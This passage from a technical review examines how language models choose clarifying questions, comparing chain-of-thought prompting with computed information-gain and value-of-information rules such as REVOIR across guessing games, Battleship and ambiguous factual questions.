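The gap between the chain-of-thought player and BED-LLM, such as 62% against 93% on animals, may not come only from how they choose questions, because BED-LLM also uses a filtered list of hypotheses when it guesses the target. The players in the third row also had such a list, along with 15 ready-made questions, but they did worse than the chain-of-thought players in 10 of 18 comparisons and better in only 7.

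Hu and colleagues found that a chain of thought lowered GPT-4's success in all ten of their comparisons. For example, when the model had no list of possibilities, its success on common items fell from 48.6% to 13.5%. The prompts may explain why BED-LLM's results were different. Hu and colleagues told the model to explain the motivation for its question and then ask it, which invites the model to justify a single idea. The prompt in BED-LLM's tests made the model review the earlier answers first. The models also differed, and neither study tried the other's prompt.

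Two other forms of written reasoning also fell short of the calculated score in Hu and colleagues' tests:

- **Sampling and voting.** GPT-4 wrote 33 chains of thought and asked the question that came up most often. This beat a single chain on all five datasets, but the most common question need not be the most informative.
- **Planning in text.** GPT-4 named the three likeliest answers and played out the rest of the conversation for each. This is close to what a planner should do, yet it did worse than asking directly on all five datasets. Three likely answers may represent the remaining possibilities badly, especially early in a game.

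A newer study supports the advantage of calculation, but only when all the possibilities matter equally. In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-72B choose from the same candidate questions that they gave to Uncertainty of Thoughts, and measured the worst case, the number of questions needed for the hardest target. The calculated score did better than the model's own choice in 9 of 10 comparisons. With 100 possible diseases, GPT-4.1 needed up to 16.2 questions when it chose for itself and 13 when the program chose.

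Cui and colleagues object to the assumption that every item is equally likely. Their method chooses questions as if an opponent had picked the item that will take longest to find, and it sometimes varies its questions at random so that no item is always hard to find. This cut the worst case for the diseases to 12.2 questions. On a sample of realistic disease frequencies, the method needed about as many questions on average as Uncertainty of Thoughts.

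In a second experiment, the researchers gave each item a weight and multiplied the number of questions by it, so that a slow diagnosis counted for more if the disease was serious. The prompt included the weights, but the information-gain score ignored them. This time the calculated score beat the model's own choice in only 4 of 8 comparisons. Unlike value of information, information gain treats a cold and a heart attack as equally important to identify. A model that reasons in words can at least consider the difference in importance, if only roughly.

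None of the models in these experiments was a reasoning model. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the open models all wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to, and it was probably brief. On the animal games with Qwen2.5-72B, asking directly took 26 minutes in total, using a chain of thought took 35, judging the candidate questions by reasoning took 45, and BED-LLM took 149. With 15 hypotheses and 15 questions, BED-LLM collects 225 predictions before choosing a question. A model choosing in one short response could not have written out that comparison.

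A reasoning model has room to do much more of it. It could list the hypotheses, check them against the earlier answers and work out what answer each one implies for a few promising questions, or it could use the same space to justify the first question it thought of. The 23-point gap on animals therefore measures what GPT-4o's brief reasoning missed, and a model trained to reason at length could close much of it.

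## How good the questions of reasoning models are

A reasoning model can compare several questions before it asks one. Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is the most direct way to test whether this improves its questions. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) reports such a test with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in a game where the player has to identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities by asking yes-or-no questions.

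### Guessing a city

A second copy of Qwen3-8B was given the city and answered the questions. A third copy kept a list of the remaining cities and removed the ones each answer ruled out. The player won if it named the city within 30 turns. In one condition the player's prompt included the current list, and in the other it included only the earlier questions and answers. Each model played 120 games per condition, three for every city.

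| Player | Won, list shown | Turns, list shown | Won, list hidden | Turns, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 100% | 8.9 | 94% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 77% | 16.0 | 8% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 100% | 7.1 | 93% | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 100% | 8.0 | 10% | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (no reasoning) | 100% | 9.3 | 81% | 18.7 |

With the list hidden, Qwen3-8B's win rate was 86 percentage points higher with reasoning than without, but most of that gap reflects how badly it plays with reasoning off. Llama-3.1-8B, an older model of the same size, won 81% of these games without reasoning. Qwen3-8B with reasoning won 13 percentage points more and took about three fewer turns.

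With reasoning off and the list hidden, Qwen3-8B won 8% of the time, mostly because it failed to name the city. Identifying one of 40 equally likely cities takes $\log_2 40 = 5.32$ bits, and the model's questions gathered 4.95 bits on average, which usually leaves only one or two cities. The model couldn't see that the list had shrunk this far, and the prompt may have made things worse with its instruction to "avoid questions that reveal the specific target", which, taken literally, would prevent the model from ever naming a city.

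The gain per turn is also less informative than it looks. Pedrozo and colleagues report 0.41 bits per turn for Qwen3-8B with reasoning and 0.17 without it when the list was hidden. Since the list holds only 5.32 bits, a game that lasts 30 turns can't average more than 0.18. We can therefore infer little from the 0.17 except that the games ran to the end. Five excellent questions followed by 25 useless ones would produce about the same average.

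The games with the list shown indicate more clearly how well the models choose questions. A perfect player would need about 5.8 turns, including the one that names the city. The larger Qwen model came fairly close, taking 7.1 turns with reasoning and 8.0 without it, although these are two separately tuned versions. Reasoning helped the smaller model much more, cutting its games from 16.0 turns to 8.9. Much of the benefit of reasoning in the hidden-list games may therefore have come from keeping track of which cities were still possible, which the player doesn't have to do when the list is shown.

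Reasoning can also make a small model worse at this kind of game. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Gemma-4-E4B, on twenty questions about animals, plants, celebrities and countries. Before any training on the game, turning on the model's reasoning lowered the share of targets it found in all four categories, and made its questions more informative only for countries. A limit of 1,024 tokens per response may have cut some of the reasoning short, and games that ended in invalid output counted as failures. Even so, the result fits the mixed record of short chains of thought in older models. Qwen3-8B had unusually large room to improve in the hidden-list games, because it won hardly any of them without reasoning.

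### The questions a model considers and rejects

Pedrozo and colleagues also examined how the Qwen models chose their questions. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract every question that a model considered in its chain of thought, then calculated how much each one would have shortened the list. The models considered between 5 and 10 questions per turn on average but asked the best of these on only 19% to 36% of turns, which suggests that they choose badly.

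| Model | List | Questions considered | Gain of the question asked | Gain of the best question | Asked the best question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Shown | 5.9 | 0.77 | 1.40 | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | Shown | 5.1 | 0.66 | 1.11 | 36% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Hidden | 7.6 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hidden | 9.7 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 19% |

However, the calculation uses the true answer to each question, which the model doesn't know when it chooses. If a share $p$ of the remaining cities would give a "yes", the realised gain is $\log_2(1/p)$ after a "yes" and $\log_2(1/(1-p))$ after a "no". Expected information gain averages the two, weighted by how likely each answer is. With 40 cities left, the two measures can differ a lot:

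| Question | Gain after "yes" | Gain after "no" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True of 20 cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True of 10 cities | 2.00 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Names one city | 5.32 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Naming a single city is a very poor opening question, but in the one game out of 40 where the guess is right, it gains more information than any other question would. Scoring questions by their realised gain therefore makes any unlikely guess look like the best choice when it happens to be right.

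The published averages show that this happened. The expected gain of a yes-or-no question can't exceed 1 bit, but when the list was shown, the best questions gained an average of 1.11 bits for the smaller model and 1.40 for the larger. Some of the excess could come from mistakes by the copy of Qwen3-8B that removed cities from the list, but picking the highest realised gain on every turn would produce an excess even if it made none. The averages stay below 1 bit when the list is hidden, but the same bias applies.

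A player that always asks the question with the highest expected gain could still score 0% on this measure. Suppose that on each turn it considers five questions in its reasoning, one that splits the list in half and four that each ask about a different quarter of it. The player should ask the first, which has the highest expected gain and always gains 1 bit. But the target is always in one of the four quarters, so the question about that quarter would gain 2 bits, and the measure counts that question as the best.

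The bias also weakens the comparison between the two models. Pedrozo and colleagues suggest that the smaller model makes up for its limited capacity by considering more questions when the list is hidden. But a longer list is more likely to include a good question by luck, and any one pick from it is less likely to be the best. If there were no ties, picking at random would find the best question about 10% of the time among the smaller model's 9.7 candidates and 13% among the larger model's 7.6. The smaller model actually found it 19% of the time and the larger model 25%, both a little under twice the random rate. By that standard, the two models chose about equally well.

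The gain from the questions the models actually asked doesn't have this problem. Each model chose its question before seeing the answer, so good and bad luck should roughly cancel out over many games.

### Scoring questions before the answer arrives

The remedy is to score every candidate question by its expected gain. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* does this for the questions that models ask in games of twenty questions. After a game, an evaluating model answers each question for every item in a pool of possible targets, using "pass" for unclear cases. A program then calculates the question's expected gain and divides it by the entropy at that point in the game, so that early and late questions can be compared. To check the scores, a person chose the better question in each of 200 pairs of possible next questions, seeing the pool and the conversation so far but not the target or which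 model had written each question. The person preferred the higher-scoring question 76.5% of the time.

Models whose questions scored higher generally identified more targets. Most narrowed the pool well at first but often failed to separate the similar items that remained. Their later questions also tended to lack a clear "yes" or "no" answer for more of the remaining items. Most clarifying questions that assistants ask resemble those late in the game, because the user's request has already ruled out nearly everything and the assistant has to tell a few similar possibilities apart.

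The same benchmark includes logic puzzles in which the model gets some rules and facts about a person and has to work out whether another statement about her is true. It can ask for more facts, and a program finds the smallest set that would settle the question whatever their values turn out to be. When that set had two facts, none of the models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, chose exactly that set more than 40% of the time. With three facts, none did so more than 20% of the time. An unnecessary extra fact counted as an error even though the prompt didn't tell the models to avoid extras, but telling them the right number helped only modestly. Models could solve the puzzles when given the missing facts, so the difficulty was in choosing what to ask for.

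These puzzles also allow a fairer assessment of the chain of thought, because the same facts are useful whatever the answers are. Some models considered mostly useful facts on their first turn, and others mostly irrelevant ones. A higher share of useful facts was associated with a better chance of recovering from a poor first question and of having enough information at the end, even after the researchers controlled for reasoning length and puzzle difficulty. With the same controls, whether the model wrote that information was missing had almost no association with success. These are correlations, but they suggest that a chain of thought that names specific things to find out is a better sign of good questions than one that only expresses doubt.

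Expected gain is still an imperfect standard, because it measures only the effect of the next question. Kriz and colleagues tested how much this matters by stopping games about animals at 160 points and having GPT-5 propose four questions at each. They then simulated eight continuations from every question. In the first three turns, the question with the highest immediate gain was also the best over the next two to five questions only about 20% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. After eight to ten turns, it was also the best 60% to 70% of the time.

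However, a model that picked its questions by immediate gain would do only slightly worse in this game than one that looked two questions ahead. Choosing the first question for its immediate gain left an average of 28.0 animals after two questions, while choosing it for the combined gain from both questions left 25.8. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since each estimate rests on eight simulated continuations.

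### Questions and shots in Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) used expected gain to compare models with people in a cooperative version of Battleship. The captain must find four hidden ships on an 8 × 8 grid and sees only the squares revealed so far. A partner sees the whole board and answers yes-or-no questions. On each turn the captain either asks a question or shoots at a square, with a limit of 15 questions and 40 shots. The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people playing in pairs. Each model played 54 games as captain on the same 18 boards, with GPT-5 as the partner.

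As in Rothe and colleagues' study, each question becomes a short program that runs on boards that fit what the captain knows. If a share $p$ of those boards gives a "yes", and one answer in ten is wrong, the expected gain is

$$\mathrm{EIG}=H_b(0.1+0.8p)-H_b(0.1),$$

where $H_b$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. The maximum is 0.531 bits, for a question that splits the boards evenly.

Grand and colleagues also tested the models with aids. With the question aid, the model writes up to ten candidates and a program asks the one with the highest expected gain. With the shot aid, a program shoots at the square most likely to contain a ship. The table shows the models' questions without any aid, followed by their targeting scores. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. A perfect game scores 1.

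| Captain | Bits per question | Questions that gain nothing | Score alone | With question aid | With shot aid | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 18.5% | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.685 | 0.741 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.450 | 0.471 | 0.727 | 0.753 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.716 | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.722 |
| People | 0.351 | 2.8% | 0.615 | | | |

GPT-5, the only reasoning model of the three, asked better questions than people and much better ones than the other two models. By the formula above, its average question was worth as much as one whose answer is yes for 32% of the possible boards. The equivalent figure was 19% for people, 15% for GPT-4o and 12% for Llama-4-Scout.

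This is a clear change from the group's earlier work. In *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's questions about partly revealed boards with those that Rothe and colleagues had collected from people. The answers could be colours, numbers or locations as well as "yes" or "no". People's questions yielded 1.27 bits of information on average, while GPT-4's yielded 0.66 to 0.77, depending on the prompt.

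The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. All three models were prompted to think step by step, so GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout also wrote a chain of thought. GPT-5 wrote about 257,000 tokens per game, compared with about 33,000 for GPT-4o, but it is also newer and stronger in other ways.

Better questions alone did little to improve the weaker models' scores. The question aid brought both models close to the maximum information gain per question but raised their scores by less than 0.03, while the shot aid raised them by about 0.3. Both models had been getting information that they couldn't turn into accurate shots. A program that asked no questions and always shot at the most likely square scored 0.614, far above either model alone and level with people, who asked about eight questions per game. The question aid raised Llama-4-Scout's score about twice as much when a program chose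 the shots.

A third aid decides on each turn whether to ask or shoot. With all three aids, Llama-4-Scout scored 0.764 and GPT-4o scored 0.782, and both usually beat an unaided GPT-5 on the same board. These gains come mostly from the program's calculations, not from the models' own reasoning.

Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with *Guess Who?*, a game about identifying a person from their features. The prompt listed 100 characters, and the player had eight questions and a single guess. The success rates over 60 games were:

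| Player | Alone | Program picks the question | Program makes the guess | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 30% | 45% | 55% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 73% | 67% | 90% |

Better questions mattered more in *Guess Who?*. They helped GPT-4o more than better guesses did, perhaps because comparing eight answers with a list of features is easier than working out where ships can fit. How much good questions improve results thus depends on how hard the answers are to use. In the Sam example, the answer is trivial to use, so nearly all of the benefit depends on asking the right question. Because of the cost, GPT-5 was not tested on *Guess Who?*.

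### Whether GPT-5 already does the calculation

In Battleship, GPT-5 scored between 0.698 and 0.722 whichever of the first two aids it had. Grand and colleagues suggest it may already use effective versions of these strategies internally. This is plausible for its shots, since replacing them with the program's choices made no real difference.

The suggestion is only partly right about GPT-5's questions. The question aid raised GPT-5's expected information gain from 0.470 bits to 0.499, which closed about half of the gap to the maximum. GPT-5 could therefore write better questions than it asked on its own, and a program could pick them out. The improvement was too small to show in GPT-5's score, which was slightly lower with the aid than without it. Even if GPT-5's own questions had been as good as the aided ones, that would not prove it had planned them, because a learned habit can also produce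 good questions on ordinary boards.

GPT-5 probably also lost points by asking only half of the questions it was allowed. With both the question and shot aids, the two weaker models, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o, scored slightly higher than GPT-5, although their questions were no more informative. Llama-4-Scout asked about 14 questions per game and GPT-4o about 12, while GPT-5 asked 7. Questions carry no penalty in this game, since only shots affect the score.

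## Deciding whether to ask or to act

Asking questions had no penalty in Battleship, but a user has to read and answer an assistant's questions. Even an informative question may therefore not be worth asking, as was the case with the one about the report's format.

To tell which questions are worth asking, an assistant has to work out how each answer would affect its plan. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Questions to Decisions* with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and rostering staff, in which only a simulated operator knows certain facts. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. Only the first deadline changes the best plan, although the two sound equally important.

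The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes, which didn't change it. This small preference for the facts that mattered disappeared on the larger tasks. In the main group of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Across all 43 tasks, its first plan had an average loss of 0.03 when it received every fact at the start and 0.60 when it had to ask, on a scale where 1 means the plan is unworkable.

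Extra questions can also lower performance. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), results on software tasks often levelled off or got worse as the number of questions grew, because the answers added irrelevant or unusable information to the model's context.

### How REVOIR compares asking with acting

REVOIR ("Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning"), a program built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, makes this decision before every message the assistant sends. In the version for factual questions, the language model lists up to five hypotheses about what the user means and rates from 0 to 10 how consistent each one is with the conversation. The program then rescales the ratings to add up to 1, so ratings of 8 for Sam Lee and 2 for Sam Ortiz would become weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A consistency rating is only a rough substitute for a probability, because "Send the report to Sam"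 is equally consistent with both Sams even if the user writes to Lee much more often.

The model then writes five candidate questions. It replies to each question as a user who holds each hypothesis would, so five questions and five hypotheses produce 25 imagined replies. After each reply, the program updates the weights and has the model write the answer it would give at that point. The model scores this answer against every hypothesis, and the weighted average of the scores is the expected reward.

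Write $w_n$ for the weight of hypothesis $n$, $R_n$ for the expected reward after the reply of a user who holds it, and $C_n$ for the cost of the question and that reply. The value of asking question $q$ is

$$V^{\text{ask}}(q)=\sum_n w_n\,(R_n-C_n).$$

The value of acting, $V^{\text{act}}$, is the expected reward of the answer the model would give now, minus a penalty for having to read it. REVOIR asks its best question if $V^{\text{ask}}$ is higher than $V^{\text{act}}$, and otherwise acts. This is the same comparison as in the Sam example, but with rewards instead of losses. After asking, REVOIR repeats the calculation with the user's actual reply. Each round looks only one step ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge is short-sighted.

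The penalty for a message depends on its length. In the main tests, the assistant's messages had no penalty up to 100 words, and the user's had none up to 50. Beyond those limits, the penalty rose steadily and reached 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the limit. A short question with a one-line reply therefore had no penalty, whereas the question in the Sam example had a penalty of 3 minutes. Developers can substitute a different penalty, such as a higher one for a user in a hurry.

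Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a variant of REVOIR called REIGN as a baseline. It receives a reward for a concentrated belief instead of a good answer, so it maximises information gain.

### When a correction is cheaper than a question

We have assumed so far that a message to the wrong person wastes 50 minutes. Suppose instead that the assistant can recall the message, and that the user needs 4 minutes to notice the mistake and reply "the other Sam". Sending to Lee at once then wastes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 minutes on average, while asking always takes 3 minutes. (The format adds an expected loss of 1 minute either way.) The question is no longer worth asking, even though it is as informative as before.

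Changing the probabilities wouldn't make asking worthwhile either. With two candidates, the less likely one has at most a 50% chance, so the expected penalty for a correction can't exceed 2.

Many earlier methods assume that the conversation ends when the assistant acts. REVOIR can treat acting as another way to get information, since a correction also reveals what the user wants. If the user can reply to the answer, the program adds a term to the value of acting:

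$$V^{\text{act}}\approx R_0+(1-w_{\max})\sum_n w_n\,(R'_n-C'_n).$$

Here $R_0$ is the value of the answer the model would give now, $R'_n$ is the expected reward after a correction from a user who holds hypothesis $n$, and $C'_n$ is the cost of that correction. The largest weight is $w_{\max}$, and $1-w_{\max}$ estimates the chance that the user will object, which is 0.2 in the Sam example. The formula simplifies by giving users who meant Lee and users who meant Ortiz the same chance of objecting, although only those who meant Ortiz would have something to correct.

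The case for acting first also depends on the user noticing the mistake. If the user catches a share $s$ of the wrong recipients and each one they miss still wastes 50 minutes, the expected loss from the recipient is

$$0.2\,\bigl(4s+50(1-s)\bigr).$$

When $s$ falls below about 0.76, this exceeds 3 and the question is once again worth asking. For real users, $s$ may well be lower than that. In the puzzle game that Poelitz and colleagues studied, people who saw only the system's usual messages missed most of its mistakes.

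Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' check of their simulated user suggests the same. They asked people to read recorded conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The people accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, and 6 of those 10 conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.

A user who notices that a plan is wrong may not explain why. In a study with 19 participants playing the operator, Tang and colleagues found that 43% of the replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. For example, "That's the wrong Sam" identifies the right one if there are two Sams, but not if there are five. The simulated user in the REVOIR tests always follows a rejection with a clarifying sentence, which makes acting first look better than it might be with real people.

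Asking can also make later corrections less likely. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people who had been asked clarifying questions spent less time reviewing the response and were more willing to use it unchanged. Mistakes about points the model had asked about were more likely to go uncorrected than other mistakes. If an assistant asks "Which Sam?" and then picks the wrong one anyway, the user may be less likely to catch the mistake.

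### REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions

CondAmbigQA is a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, each listed with its possible meanings. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested on 380 question-meaning pairs drawn from 200 of the questions. GPT-4o-mini played the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.495 when it answered directly and 0.619 when it saw the correct answer and only had to put it in its own words, so the range that matters is only 0.124 wide.

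The most relevant baseline for chain of thought is ReAct, a common prompt format in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Here the model wrote a one-sentence thought and then either asked a question or answered. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, first when its answer ended the conversation and then when the user could correct it. The numbers after REVOIR and REIGN are how many free words the assistant and the user had.

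| Method | Questions | Score | Questions plus corrections | Score with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Ask until the belief is concentrated | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| REIGN (100/50) | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR (100/50) | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR (200/100) | 4.0 | 0.544 | 3.1 | 0.562 |

With about four questions each, ReAct and REVOIR scored almost the same, but REVOIR used more than six times as many tokens. However, REVOIR came close to ReAct's score with half as many questions. A vote among 20 ReAct samples scored 0.564 without corrections, higher than REVOIR at any setting, but needed 5.6 questions. REVOIR scored higher once the researchers subtracted more than 0.008 points per question, or 0.002 per question or correction when corrections were possible.

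When corrections were possible, ReAct asked more questions, 4.5 instead of 3.8, even though its prompt allowed it to commit to an answer sooner and rely on feedback. REVOIR asked fewer at every setting. With 200 and 100 free words, it asked 1.7 questions instead of 4.0 and relied on 1.3 corrections. Its total of questions and corrections fell at every setting except the lowest, where it rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

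REVOIR had a clearer lead with the stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, scoring higher than every version of ReAct. When the answer was final, the two methods that aim for certainty came close to REVOIR's score, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

### REVOIR on household tasks

ADAPT is a simulated household in which an assistant prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The score is the share of preferences satisfied at the end. All methods used Llama-3.1-70B, and REVOIR had to ask all its questions before starting work, while the baselines could ask along the way. These are the results for users whose profiles were available for training or as examples:

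| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 22.2 |
| REVOIR, whole sets of preferences | 35.0% | 2.3 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences | 51.5% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences and example users | 58.8% | 2.1 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The best version of REVOIR beat the fine-tuned model by almost 15 points while asking about a fifth as many questions. For users who were not in the examples, it scored 56.0%, compared with 42.9% for the fine-tuned model.

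Most of this gain probably has little to do with deciding when to ask. ReAct and every version of REVOIR asked roughly two questions. When REVOIR's hypotheses were whole sets of preferences and it had no profiles of other users, it did no better than ReAct. It gained more than 16 points when it tracked the probability of each preference separately, and another 7 when it was also given profiles of other users. The same decision rule was much more useful with better hypotheses, which fits the earlier evidence on incomplete lists.

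### Computed rules and prompted judgement

Researchers were prompting models to reason about whether to ask or act before reasoning models existed. In 2023, Yang Deng and colleagues proposed proactive chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons about what to do next, such as asking a clarifying question, before it writes its reply. The prompt includes an instruction to consider asking, but no formula for deciding whether a question is worth asking.

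*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a computed rule with this sort of judgement. The rule resembles REVOIR's. The model estimates the probabilities and predicts the user's replies. A program then subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive. In the prompted version, the model itself decides when to stop asking. The tests included a game of guessing one of 100 animals, worth 1 point, and a diagnosis among 15 diseases, worth 10.

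With GPT-4.1, the prompted version asked too many questions when identifying animals and too few when identifying diseases or recommending flights. It asked 17.8 questions per animal and identified 68% of the animals, while the computed rule asked 11.8 and identified 76%. For diseases, it asked 6.3 questions and was right 53% of the time, while the rule asked 8.1 and was right 78% of the time. For flights, it asked about 0.5 questions per user and earned a reward of 0.20, while the rule asked 1.5 and earned 0.36.

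This is a weak test of whether a model can weigh the value of a question against its penalty by reasoning in words. The published prompts for the guessing games leave out both the points for a correct answer and the penalty for asking a question. They instruct the model to guess when it is ready or has enough information. The program's rule used both figures, so the prompted model lost partly because it didn't have them.

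A fixed confidence threshold has the same weakness. In one diagnosis, the threshold method stopped after nine questions because the model was 90% confident in the wrong answer, irritable bowel syndrome. The computed rule continued to the thirteenth question and reached the right diagnosis, constipation. In an animal guessing game, the threshold method took 17 questions to reach the required confidence in the correct answer, alpaca, which the computed rule had guessed after eight.

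The computed rule did worse when the penalty for asking was high. With a penalty of 0.20 per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a combined score of −0.96 on the two guessing games, while never asking would have scored 0. The other penalties tested ranged from 0.01 to 0.10. With correct estimates, a rule that asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model must have overestimated the benefit of its questions. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals, and *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) also treats calibrated probabilities as key to good decisions when gathering information carries a penalty.

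### More reasoning effort, fewer questions

A reasoning model could make REVOIR's comparison in its own text. To test whether GPT-5.4-mini would, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran the ReAct agent on CondAmbigQA at each of the model's five effort levels, with up to ten questions per conversation.

With reasoning switched on, the model asked very few questions above low effort. Its scores improved only a little and didn't rise steadily with effort. At every level it scored below REVOIR, which used the same model with reasoning switched off, so the extra reasoning didn't replace REVOIR's explicit comparison.

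The researchers repeated the test with two other models and report similar trends, though each model behaved somewhat differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 has no effort setting of this kind, so they varied its thinking budget from 1,024 to 12,288 tokens. It asked very few questions under every method, including REVOIR, and almost none when the user could correct it, except in the version that maximised information gain. Because it asked so few questions, its results are weak evidence about the effect of effort.

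With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that could ask questions, apparently because they covered several meanings at once. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and several television versions, while GPT-5.4-mini named only the actor from 1947. The grading didn't penalise longer answers. Covering every meaning is a sensible alternative to asking when the user can skip what they don't need, such as when an assistant sends Sam both the PDF and the slides. It isn't suitable when acting on every meaning would do harm, such as sending a confidential report to both people named Sam.

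Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that reasoning models don't use their extra tokens to consider whether a question would help, and instead appear to use them to improve the answer. Gemini's results fit this explanation well, but GPT-5.4-mini's fit less well because its answers didn't improve much. The conclusion is also based on question counts and scores, not on the content of the reasoning. A model that considered a question at length and decided against asking it would produce the same counts. That could easily happen here, because the models were prompted to ask only if clarification would substantially help, and a model with more room to reason might apply this condition more strictly.

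Studies of the reasoning itself suggest a somewhat different explanation. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable problems. The prompt warned that information might be missing and instructed the models to abstain in that case and stop reasoning as soon as possible. Abstaining could mean asking a question, hedging or declining to answer. The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of the chain of thought, then kept reasoning. When they answered anyway, they often estimated the missing number, for instance by assuming a typical number of students on a campus.

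This matches what Huang, Qin and colleagues saw in R1 and Qwen3. When a premise was missing, the models usually tried to work around it, noticing the gap but using their chains of thought to fill it themselves. Extra effort gives a model more room to do that, and the answer may then seem well enough supported that a question looks unnecessary.

Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the problem to reasoning training. The reasoning models were better at answering complete problems than at abstaining on incomplete ones, while the ordinary instruction-tuned versions from the same families tended to be better at abstaining. Reasoning training could explain some of this difference just by making models better at solving the complete problems.

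The pattern also appears in programming. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), thinking improved the code when the requirements were complete but did little to improve clarifying questions, even though runs with thinking could use eight times as many tokens as runs without it. Good questions may not need much reasoning. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training improved an assistant's results while cutting its internal reasoning by about 1,550 tokens per round.

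### A study in which reasoning went with more questions

An earlier study seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) used 100 recorded conversations in which one person, the architect, tells another, the builder, how to assemble a structure from coloured blocks in a Minecraft-like world. They stopped each conversation at points where an instruction was ambiguous or the human builder had asked something, and had language models take the builder's next turn.

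| Builder | Replies with a question | Questions about an ambiguous object or place |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, told to think step by step | 303 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B, shown an example of reasoning | 327 | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 | 5 |

Madge and colleagues conclude that approaches with reasoning ask more questions and more relevant ones, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They count the Llama 3 models as reasoning models, though these don't write a long chain of thought before answering as R1 does. The model that asked the most questions was a Llama 3 model, and it was much larger than the others. R1 asked more than Llama 2, but it is also a newer model, so the difference may not come from reasoning.

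The comparison within Llama 2 is easier to interpret. Telling the model to think step by step raised the number of questions by about 10%. Showing it an example raised the number further, but the example ended with a question about which blue block the architect meant, so the model may have copied the asking as well as the reasoning. The counts of relevant questions are not reliable enough to rank the models, because there were only 16 such ambiguities and only one person judged the replies.

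The human builders asked about none of those 16. They usually acted on their best guess, and when they asked before acting, they mostly asked about something the task left open, such as the colour or orientation of the blocks. They also often placed the blocks first and then asked "like that?", which none of the models did. This makes sense when a misplaced block is easy to remove, because the builder can get a correction by asking a short question. But when one architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", the builder guessed and then had to rebuild a lot. A model given the same instruction asked whether this meant a mirror image.

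### What could explain the difference

The two experiments differ in much more than the amount of reasoning:

| | CondAmbigQA | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction about asking | Ask only if it would substantially help | Must ask if an instruction may be unclear |
| Asking and acting | One or the other in each message | Both in the same reply |
| What the researchers varied | Effort within one model | Prompts and models |
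| Typical gap | Which version of a fact the user means | Colour, position or direction |

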